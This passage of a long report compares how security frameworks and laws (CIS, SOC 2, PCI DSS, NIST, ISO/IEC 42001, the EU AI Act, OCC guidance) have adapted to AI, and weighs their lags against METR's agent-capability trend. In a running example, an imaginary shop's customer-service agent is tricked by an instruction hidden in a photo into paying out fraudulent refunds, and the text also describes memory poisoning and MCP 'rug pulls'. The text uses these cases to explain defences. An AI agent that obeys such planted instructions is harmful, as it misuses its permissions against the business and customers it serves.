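Elsewhere, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* gives the NIST share as 56.41%, and its summary table swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. The paper's own counts put the three documents almost level, so they do not support its finding that the British toolkit has the largest gap.

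The choice of concerns is also open to question. NIST deliberately left limits and intervals to each organisation, so a reader looking for gaps will find them on nearly every page. The paper sometimes calls the NIST document the framework and sometimes the Playbook, a longer companion with suggested actions, and a longer text gives readers more to object to. The five researchers agreed closely with one another (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show that they judged the risks correctly. They illustrate the NIST concerns with cases such as the 2015 theft of records from the health insurer Anthem, which was not an AI failure and happened eight years before the framework existed.

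Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including a small expert panel, subjective ratings and concerns they may have missed. They also accept that none of the three documents was meant as a list of security controls. They are still right on the more modest point that a company using the NIST framework as its security standard has to supply most of the specifics itself.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) includes a table that rates the NIST framework on eight dimensions and gives it a plain "no" on three. The table is meant to justify the paper's own method, which turns risk assessment into rules that a computer can run, so a voluntary guide like NIST's was bound to do badly.

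*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) makes the comparison in the other direction, using the Generative AI Profile to look for gaps in its own list of risks. It covers seven of the profile's twelve areas directly and four partly, and misses intellectual property. Starting from the taxonomy and looking for matches in the profile would not have revealed that omission. The researchers assessed their own work, but they used a list they had not written and reported the gap. They also explain that a technical audit can check whether a model leaks confidential information but can't settle questions of copyright or patents, so even a complete audit of the system would leave part of the profile unexamined.

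The difficulty for the European research project GuardAI was finding the relevant standards among the many that exist. Its *Review of EU and international standards* (2026) collected 886 standards, screened them by title and scope, and chose two for detailed analysis, both on testing the robustness of neural networks. Screening by title is quick, but it could miss a useful clause on AI in a general security standard.

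## AI guidance for CIS, SOC 2 and PCI

Most companies that adopt AI already follow at least one older security framework. CIS, the AICPA and the PCI Security Standards Council have started fitting AI into theirs, so that users don't have to search hundreds of AI standards for a place to start. So far they have issued guidance and proposals but have not changed their requirements.

### Three guides from CIS

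On 3 December 2025 CIS (2025) announced that it would write two companion guides with the security companies Astrix and Cequence, one on AI agents and the other on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic had introduced MCP, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, a year earlier. CIS published both guides on 20 April 2026, along with a third on language models.

Each CIS guide covers one part of an AI system. Suppose a customer asks Fennel, the imaginary furniture shop, for a refund. The language model reads the message, which may contain a prompt injection. The agent built on that model looks up the order, decides what to do and may then send a request to the payment software through MCP. The first guide covers cleaning inputs, the second covers limiting the agent's reasoning, and the third covers checking tool requests. With MCP, a company can grant each capability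 separately, according to CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026), so Fennel could let the agent look up orders but not issue refunds.

The guides go through the 18 CIS Controls and explain how each safeguard applies to AI. Like NIST's overlays, they mostly explain existing text. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) says this is because CIS wrote the Controls before generative AI became an enterprise platform. That explanation is a little generous to CIS, because version 8.1 came out in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT. TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* reports that the updates in that version dealt with other matters, such as a new edition of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

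The CIS language model guide is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about model updates. It lists updates by the provider among the risks that companies must address, so Fennel would have a written reason to test its supplier's new model instead of treating the update as routine maintenance.

### An agent with its own account

The quarterly account review in Control 5 catches accounts that stay active after someone leaves a job, but an AI agent has no equivalent departure. It acts through non-human identities, such as service accounts (accounts that programs use) and API keys (secret codes that let one program use another). Sander (2026) explains in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* that these credentials determine what an agent can read, change and run.

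The Controls already covered such accounts in part. Safeguard 5.5 requires an inventory of service accounts that records each one's purpose, owning department and review date, and it requires a review at least every quarter. CIS notes that teams often share these accounts and sometimes discover them only during an audit. This requirement therefore applied to Fennel's agent before anyone wrote a guide about agents.

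The table compares an ordinary account review with how Fennel might apply the measures in *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, CIS's summary of the agent guide.

| Question | An employee's account | The agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for it? | The employee and the head of department | The department that owns the agent |
| What may it do? | Whatever the employee's job requires | Use only approved tools, within set limits |
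| When does the company check? | Every quarter, and yearly for privileges | At every tool call, as well as in the regular reviews |
| Who approves risky actions? | Depends on company procedure | A person, before any high-impact action |
| What record remains? | Log-ins and other logged events | A trace of each action the agent took |

The check at every tool call matters because of the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks an agent into misusing permissions it legitimately holds. Fennel's agent would pass the quarterly review because it has a valid account, a named owner and permission to issue refunds, but it could still pay a stranger who hid an instruction in a photo.

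According to Sander's summary of the guides, a model's output must never authorise an action, and ordinary software with fixed rules must make that decision. If an agent requests a $200 payment to a customer, a separate program should check the request before any money moves.

How much this helps depends on the rules. In the earlier attack, each of the 60 refunds was for $200, exactly the agent's limit, so a program that checked only the amount would have approved them all. Fennel would have needed a rule that matched each refund to a real order and a recorded complaint, or one that stopped payments after an unusual number of refunds. Human approval might also have stopped the attack, but only if Fennel had classed a $200 refund as a high-impact action.

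Inventories can also be incomplete or inaccurate. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* rates Microsoft's own toolkit as fully covering Safeguard 5.1 because it keeps a registry of agent identities, but a registry can list only the agents that someone has registered. In a Cloud Security Alliance study that TechInformed cites, 54% of organisations reported having between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. Even a complete inventory can become inaccurate, because the operator of an MCP server can change what a tool does after a company has approved it. The MCP guide covers this trick, known as a "rug pull".

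CIS also distinguishes agents that run on a provider's systems from those on the company's own systems or a user's device, because whoever runs the agent controls its memory and logs. This is another case of shared responsibility. If Fennel's supplier ran the agent, Fennel might be unable to produce the action trace an assessor asked for.

The agent's memory needs protection because an attacker who plants a false note in it, such as "this customer always gets refunds", can influence decisions weeks later. CIS therefore wants companies to control access to memory, set rules for deleting it, and validate its contents before the agent uses them.

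### Risks outside the CIS guides

The three guides may provide "full coverage without duplication or gaps between layers," as CIS claims, but they don't cover all of AI. The first is limited to text-centric generative systems, so it was not written for image generators or for the program that sorts job applications in Fennel's personnel department.

The risks that CIS lists are also security risks: leaked data, poisoned sources, unauthorised actions and corrupted records. It does not list unfair decisions or bad advice. A supplier could apply every safeguard and its agent could still tell a customer to hang a heavy bookcase on a plasterboard wall. That limit is reasonable for a security catalogue, but it means that a supplier's use of the guides is not evidence that its AI gives good answers.

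### Two vendors as co-authors

According to Sander, Astrix's field chief technology officer, the company was the principal author of the guides on language models and agents and contributed to the one on MCP. Astrix sells software that finds AI agents and manages their credentials. Sander advises readers to start with an inventory of models, agents, MCP software and credentials, which closely matches what the company sells.

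Cequence sells security for the interfaces between programs. Three days after the guide was published, the company's head of marketing matched the guide's recommendations to features of Cequence's AI Gateway (Dasher, 2026, *CIS MCP Security Guide*). Dasher writes that the guide defines what companies should do and the product "operationalizes it".

The vendors' commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong. Listing accounts and limiting their access were standard practice long before either company had an AI product to sell. A small firm can start with a spreadsheet and the permission settings it already has. The two vendors also see how their customers' agents use credentials, which volunteers from other fields might not. NIST similarly accepted a vendor's interest in return for its expertise when it wrote its container guide with an employee of Twistlock.

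The vendors' interests are more likely to have affected what the guides emphasize. Both vendors sell access controls, and the guides focus mostly on access. A company that sold tests of models' answers might have pushed for more coverage of accuracy, or of when not to use an agent.

### Proposed AI wording for SOC 2

SOC 2 accountants still use the 2017 Trust Services Criteria, with the points of focus revised in 2022. Tevora (2026), a security consultancy, confirmed that these were still current in August. The AICPA finished the revision shortly before ChatGPT came out, and no criterion deals specifically with AI.

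The AICPA proposed a new edition in late October 2026. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that it would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add requirements in areas that need more attention. New points of focus would cover:

- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation and data poisoning
- management of training data
- disclosure of AI-generated output
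- risks from automated decisions

Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the text, it will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants may adopt it earlier. A company whose twelve-month examination period began in January 2028 would give customers its first report under the new criteria in early 2029, more than six years after ChatGPT's release.

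Using points of focus limits the effect, because organisations don't have to address every one, as Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* confirms. Fennel could therefore skip the point on prompt manipulation and still get a favourable opinion, though doing so without a good reason would be harder because the accountant could refer to the published point. If AI appears only in the points of focus, the new edition will end SOC 2's guidance lag but not its requirement lag.

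A second proposal, which may matter as much to customers, would update the criteria for describing a company's system in a SOC 2 report. The AICPA asked for comments on it on 17 November, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Customers should learn from that description that a supplier has put an AI agent in its product, and what the agent can do.

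### What SOC 2 auditors test now

SOC 2 auditors are already asking about AI without needing new criteria. Giordano (2026), who runs a small compliance consultancy, reports that every SOC 2 engagement it has handled in 2026 included questions about AI under the risk assessment criteria. Auditors wanted an inventory of the AI systems in scope and a risk assessment for each, and they asked how the company had changed its access reviews now that AI might issue tickets or generate approvals. One consultancy's clients are a small sample, but the questions are sensible.

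The accountant must first decide whether the AI is relevant to the service that the SOC 2 report describes. Fennel's customer-service agent is relevant, but a chatbot that staff used only to draft advertisements probably would not be. KPMG's webcast notice, *The future of SOC reporting*, lists data quality, model reliability, bias and explainability among the AI risks that companies and their auditors should consider.

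But testing a control on bias doesn't show that a model is fair. An accountant can give assurance on the controls around a model much more easily than on its output. For Fennel, the accountant could check that staff ran the 500 sample questions before each release, that someone reviewed the wrong answers, and that nobody released a version over the 3% limit. The opinion would cover whether Fennel followed its procedure, not whether the agent's answers are right.

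One technical difficulty is that a language model's answers vary, and there may be no agreed correct answer to compare them with. A payroll program, by contrast, should calculate the same wage from the same inputs every time, so an accountant can check it by recalculating a sample.

A company that includes SOC 2's optional category of processing integrity needs controls to make its processing accurate, so the accountant's examination comes closer to checking the output. An accountant could also report a measured result, such as the error rate of one version of an AI system on a fixed set of questions. That would be evidence about the system's behaviour, but only for that version and those questions.

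In October 2026 the AICPA also announced a separate certification for AI systems and agents, with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of such systems, though they have an obvious interest in describing it that way. A customer who receives this certificate should not treat it as a SOC 2 report or assume that the two have the same scope.

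### AI in card payments and in the assessor's hands

Auditors use AI themselves, which creates a different risk. In October 2026, the AICPA issued advice for auditors of financial statements that partly covers AI tools in audit work but does not cover SOC 2. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports the AICPA's warning that AI can distort evidence and judgments unless firms strengthen supervision and professional scepticism.

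The PCI Security Standards Council had issued guidelines on its own assessors' use of AI in 2025. Assessors may use it for tasks such as reviewing documents and drafting reports, but a human assessor must check the tool's work and remains responsible for the findings. The assessor should also tell the client that AI is being used. These precautions are sensible because software can fill hundreds of reports with the same conclusions, as the Delve files appeared to show, but they don't change what a company must do to pass.

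The Council also published principles in 2025 for using AI in payment environments. They largely apply familiar security advice to AI, such as limiting a system's access and logging its actions. They don't change any PCI DSS requirements either, and version 4.0.1 has none specific to AI.

The existing requirements can still be strict. Suppose a customer types a card number and its three-digit security code into Fennel's chat. The agent is now in scope because it handles card data. PCI DSS requires stored card numbers to be unreadable, including those in chat logs, and forbids Fennel to keep the security code after the payment is authorised, even in encrypted form. If the message also goes to the company that supplies the language model, Fennel has to manage that company as a service provider. An assessor could find several failures even though the standard doesn't mention AI. Fennel's best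 defence is probably to keep readable card data away from the agent, the same approach as for shopkeepers' phones.

The standard offers less guidance on the agent's decisions. An agent that refunds the wrong person without exposing a card number may not violate any requirement.

### Dates and binding force

In the table, the starting date for language models is ChatGPT's release, and for MCP it is the protocol's release. For agents, it is 23 March 2023, when OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services.

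| Technology and release date | Document | Published | Lag | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 30 November 2022 | CIS language model guide | 20 April 2026 | 3 years 5 months | Voluntary |
| AI agents, 23 March 2023 | CIS agent guide | 20 April 2026 | 3 years 1 month | Voluntary |
| MCP, 25 November 2024 | CIS MCP guide | 20 April 2026 | 1 year 5 months | Voluntary |
| Language models, 30 November 2022 | Draft SOC 2 criteria | October 2026 | 3 years 11 months to the draft | None yet; would apply from 31 December 2027 |
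| Language models, 30 November 2022 | PCI guidelines on assessors' use of AI | 2025 | 2 to 3 years | Guidance; no change to PCI DSS |
| Language models, 30 November 2022 | PCI principles for payment environments | 2025 | 2 to 3 years | Guidance; no change to PCI DSS |

The start date for agents is the most debatable. Early plugins did little without a person directing them, so a reader might prefer to count from January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser by itself. That would cut the lag for the CIS agent guide to 1 year 3 months.

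## Laws and supervisors that rely on AI standards

Companies can be fined for ignoring the EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, whereas ignoring the CIS guides on AI risks losing a customer. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards that did not exist when it passed.

### The presumption of conformity

The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. If Fennel, the imaginary furniture shop, operated in the EU, the program that sorts its job applications would probably be high-risk, but its customer-service agent probably would not.

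Articles 9 to 15 of the Act cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Their requirements are broad. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards that are supposed to fill in the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) may ignore the standard, but then has to make its own case for compliance.

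A missing standard matters more to manufacturers covered by product laws that let them assess their own products without an outside body. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, they can do this for a high-risk AI product only if they have applied harmonised standards covering all the requirements for such systems. The Commission can issue "common specifications" as a substitute. If neither is available, the manufacturer must pay for an outside assessment.

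### What CEN and CENELEC have finished

The Commission made its request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. It asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. This is where the standards stood in early December 2026.

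| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent out for comment on 7 May 2026 |
| Several other drafts | Risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and other subjects | Apparently none cited |

According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), the quality management draft went out for comment on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after its due date. The cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late at the same stage. According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 takes legal effect on 14 October 2026, three years and five months after the request. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, so even the first standard would have come ten weeks too late.

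In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by allowing the committee to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier round of comments and voting went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary, and left outstanding comments for the next version of the standard. The two bodies also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that these steps could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. EN 18286 still had a final vote, which closed on 11 June 2026.

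These committees in effect decide what counts as complying with a law, so their openness is also a concern. After a complaint, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission in late November to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is already dated. It spends about eleven pages on measures against corrupted training data, misleading inputs, theft of confidential information and similar problems, but only about one page on threats specific to generative models, and no heading mentions agents. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it includes tests and acceptance criteria. It also lets a provider substitute another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its documentation.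 This is similar to a compensating control in PCI assessments.

### How the dates moved

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk requirements were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

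In the recitals, the European Union's lawmakers justify the delay mainly by the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance, and by the slow creation of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Finished standards would therefore not have removed the whole case for delay.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal tied the start of the requirements more closely to the standards. Stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply once the Commission judged that adequate standards or other tools existed, as CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains. The dates that became law were only the latest possible start dates in that proposal. Parliament and the Council made them fixed, so the requirements will apply in December 2027 whether or not CEN and CENELEC have finished the standards.

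The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the requirements start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell new copies of the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Someone will have to decide which changes are significant, as Fennel had to under ISO/IEC 42001.

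The amendment also adds a list of technologies that assessment bodies must use to describe their competence. The list places "agentic AI" under other emerging technologies, the category for anything the remaining codes don't cover.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal, so a certificate gives no presumption of conformity. The standard also defines risk differently from the AI Act. In iTeh Standards' copy, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and an organisation measures it against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Fennel's managers can accept a risk under ISO/IEC 42001 because it fits their objectives, but a regulator would ask how the risk affects job applicants.

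EN 18286 was written for the Act and covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act. Because EN 18286 is still a management standard, a provider that follows it has good evidence of its own working practices but still needs to show that its hiring tool is accurate enough.

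ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in March 2026. National standards bodies now publish the same text under a new title, which may make it easier to put in contracts. Adoption alone does not give the standard legal effect, which would require a citation. iTeh Standards lists the AI Act beside the draft cybersecurity standard but not beside ISO/IEC 42001. A certified company can still reuse its records, risk assessments and division of responsibilities.

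### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind Fennel's agent, the EU used a code of practice as a substitute for standards. Independent experts drafted it in about nine months, with comments from around 1,000 participants, which was far quicker than any of the standards. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, two months late but before the developers' duties began on 2 August. The code covers transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

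Signing the code of practice has limited legal effect. Developers can rely on it to show that they meet their duties if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the amending regulation confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity.

The speed also left questions open. Commitment 8 of the code requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for serious risks (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), fund them properly, and promote a "healthy risk culture". How to interpret that commitment was still an open question in October 2026, fifteen months after the code came out, when the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis and a detailed checklist. The EU got its text early and then needed supplementary guidance, much as the PCI Council did.

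### State laws that give credit for a framework

Some American states reward companies for following a framework instead of requiring them to follow it. This approach predates AI laws. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the CIS Controls or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. When the framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

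| State law | Role of the AI frameworks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, House Bill 149 | Part of a defence, for a company that finds its own violation through internal review while substantially following NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 24-205 | Part of a defence, for a company that finds and fixes its own violation and follows the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026; later status uncertain |
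| Montana, Senate Bill 212 | Operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI must consider such frameworks when writing a risk policy | Signed in 2025; gives no defence |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Large developers must publish how they use national and international standards | In force since 1 January 2026; gives no defence |

Colorado's law gave the most explicit credit to both frameworks, but legislators were still debating its replacement in spring 2026, so a company should check the current statute before relying on that defence. The Texas defence is narrower than it looks. The law mainly bans intentional misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and a well-kept risk register would do little to help a company accused of that.

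Both defences refer to the latest version of the NIST document, so the law isn't tied to an old edition. But the latest Generative AI Profile was published in July 2024, before most of today's agents existed. NIST also doesn't certify companies, so a company would have to prove to the state's attorney general or a court that it had followed a document containing many optional actions.

### The bank examiners' framework

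Bank supervisors don't have to wait for a standards committee. On 4 November 2026 the OCC, the federal regulator that had fined Capital One, used *Super Intelligence* (2026) to announce a framework for its own examiners. Banks can't choose these examiners, unlike the auditors in the earlier chapters.

The OCC's guidance on model risk dated from 2011, and banks could not get a clear answer on whether a language model counted as a "model", according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog. New guidance replaced it in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI, which are the main subject of the November framework.

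It has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit. The OCC advises examiners that a bank may classify its AI by what would happen if it failed, how much it can do by itself and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how technically sophisticated it is. By those criteria, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

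Suppose a bank's fee-refund agent suffers the same attack as Fennel. An examiner could ask whether the bank had documented what the agent may do, who can suspend it, and whether anyone had tested the suspension. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events would have been right for Fennel, because its 60 fraudulent refunds were 0.6% of a normal week's 10,000 conversations and would hardly have moved an average.

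The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A sensible bank will still prepare for examiners' questions. But an examiner who finds that nobody can switch off the agent must base any formal criticism on existing law or general principles of sound banking.

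The OCC took three years and eleven months after ChatGPT's release to publish the framework. Revising it should be quicker, because the OCC calls it a "living document" and can change it without a vote of national bodies. That also leaves banks less certain about what will satisfy the next examiner.

Card brands and banks enforce PCI DSS by contract, so it doesn't depend on legislation, though Nevada has also written it into state law. The PCI Security Standards Council publishes each requirement before anyone has to meet it. For AI, the EU instead set the duty and its date first, then commissioned the detail. The PCI method prevents a duty from taking effect before its standard exists, but only because the Council leaves new risks out of the requirements until it has wording for them. The method also protects the card industry's own interests, and nobody has a similar contract on behalf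 of job applicants rejected by AI systems.

### Waiting for standards or enforcing without them

The best argument for waiting is that companies and regulators need to agree on what counts as compliance. A supplier might test its hiring tool on 2,000 past applications and satisfy the authority in one EU country, but another country's authority might demand separate results for older applicants. The amending regulation mentions the risk of uneven enforcement, along with higher costs. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* adds that standards make it easier to turn legal requirements into working procedures. Danish Standards develops and sells standards, but its point is fair, especially for small companies without lawyers.

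But waiting leaves the job applicants without the protection of these requirements. It also gives companies that dislike the rules a reason not to hurry, and some of these companies have experts on the drafting committees. The fixed dates are better than the Commission's original plan because they remove most of that incentive.

Broad duties can work without a detailed standard. The OCC fined Capital One over its cloud risks when the main catalogues still contained little about cloud computing. The EU regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than five months after lawmakers adopted it. It covers even general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a phrase that no harmonised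 standard defines.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest where a company must prove a technical property, such as accuracy or resistance to attack, before it can sell a system, and weak for simpler duties. The EU postponed both kinds together. One of the simpler duties requires a company that uses a high-risk system to have a competent person oversee it, and Fennel could appoint someone to check its hiring program now.

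## Whether AI repeats the earlier pattern

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. But guidance on AI has not been unusually slow to appear in the older control catalogues, compared with guidance on cloud computing and containers.

### The lags side by side

The table gives the lags in years, counted from the launches of Amazon's EC2, the iPhone, Docker, ChatGPT and ChatGPT's plugins. "ISO" means ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion standards, and PCI's mobile figures are for card payments on ordinary phones.

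| Technology and starting date | Guidance lag | Requirement lag | Enforcement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, August 2006 | PCI 4.8, SOC 2 about 5, ISO 7.9, CIS about 13 | CIS 11.6, PCI 15.6, ISO 16.2 | PCI 17.6, ISO 19.2 |
| Mobile devices, June 2007 | ISO minus 2, PCI 4.9, CIS 8.3, SOC 2 at most 9.8 | ISO minus 1.7, CIS at most 8.3, PCI 10.6 | No common date |
| Containers, March 2013 | PCI 5.1, CIS 8.2 | CIS 8.2, PCI 9.0 | PCI 11.0 |
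| Language models, November 2022 | PCI 2 to 3, CIS 3.4, ISO 3.9 | None after 4.0 years | None |
| AI agents, March 2023 | CIS 3.1 | None after 3.7 years | None |

This seems to support the hypothesis that guidance on AI came sooner than guidance on containers, while binding requirements that name the technology are still mostly missing. Whether AI guidance came sooner depends on what counts as guidance. CIS published recommended settings for Docker after only 2.1 years. The table leaves them out because they don't explain how to apply the CIS Controls, but for an engineer who needed safe settings, CIS was quicker with containers than with language models.

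The comparison also depends on the starting dates. ChatGPT's release marks the start of wide public use, whereas Docker's marks the arrival of a tool for programmers. The next table shows the guidance lags recalculated from a second set of dates. A dash means there is no separate guidance to compare.

| Technology | Second starting date | PCI | CIS | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | October 2008, EC2 leaves its trial | 4.8 → 2.7 | 13 → 11 | 7.9 → 5.8 |
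| Mobile devices | July 2008, Apple opens the App Store | 4.9 → 3.9 | 8.3 → 7.3 | −2 → −3 |
| Containers | June 2014, Docker is ready for production | 5.1 → 3.8 | 8.2 → 6.9 | – |
| Language models | June 2020, OpenAI offers GPT-3 to developers | 2 to 3 → 4.6 to 5.6 | 3.4 → 5.9 | 3.9 → 6.3 |
| AI agents | January 2025, OpenAI releases Operator | – | 3.1 → 1.3 | – |

With the second set of dates, the PCI Council was slower with language models than with containers. The fairest comparison probably takes one date from each set, Docker's release in 2013 and GPT-3's in 2020, because that is when outside programmers could first use each technology. Measured from those releases, the Council took about five years both times. CIS was faster with language models whichever dates one picks, as long as the Docker settings don't count. So the first half of the hypothesis is only partly right, and the Council's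 apparent improvement comes from the choice of dates.

The second half holds for any starting date, because none of the four assessed texts has a requirement specific to AI. However, this is weak evidence that AI is being handled worse. None of the four had a requirement that named the cloud four years after EC2's launch, or one that named containers four years after Docker's release. CIS was the first to name containers, 8.2 years after that release. The lag for AI will be longer only if none of the four has a requirement that names AI by early 2031.

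Legislation has addressed AI sooner than the catalogues have. The EU's requirements for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, 2.7 years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, the deadline for US agencies to bring the cloud services they already used into FedRAMP came 7.8 years after EC2's launch.

### Doublings in one revision cycle

Calendar time may be the wrong measure if AI changes faster than containers did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's "time horizon".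 An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent takes.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated slower growth, with a doubling time of 130.8 days for models released since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019.

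Dividing the length of a revision by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that fit into it.

| Revision | Length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 130.8 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's incident guide SP 800-61, draft to final text | 12 months | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| SOC 2 criteria, October 2026 draft to planned start | 14 months | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| ISO's new limit for reaching the approval stage | 36 months | 10.0 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
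| ISO/IEC 27090, project start to publication | 49 months | 13.6 | 11.4 | 7.6 |

If the trend continued, the length of tasks that agents can handle would double between 5.6 and 10 times while a committee used all of its 36 months. By the time the committee finished its text, agents could handle tasks about 48 to 1,000 times as long as when it started.

NIST's guide to security incidents is an example. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced an edition from August 2012. NIST's *Incident Response* page dates the latest draft to 3 April 2024 and the final version to 3 April 2025. By November 2026, 19 months after publication, NIST was already listing the guide for another update because of AI. At the current rate, 19 months is enough time for about five doublings.

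The doubling trend is only worth extrapolating a few years at a time. If it continued for the lifetime of the new edition, and that edition lasted as long as the old one, task length would double 42 times, from 40 hours to about 20 billion years, which is impossible.

### What the sum leaves out

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. METR treats its human completion times as exact, even where few people tried a task or none succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler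 couldn't test.

Individual estimates are much rougher. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

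Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects the older part of the trend. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost steadily with the logarithm of human time, so more recent doublings are easier to compare with one another.

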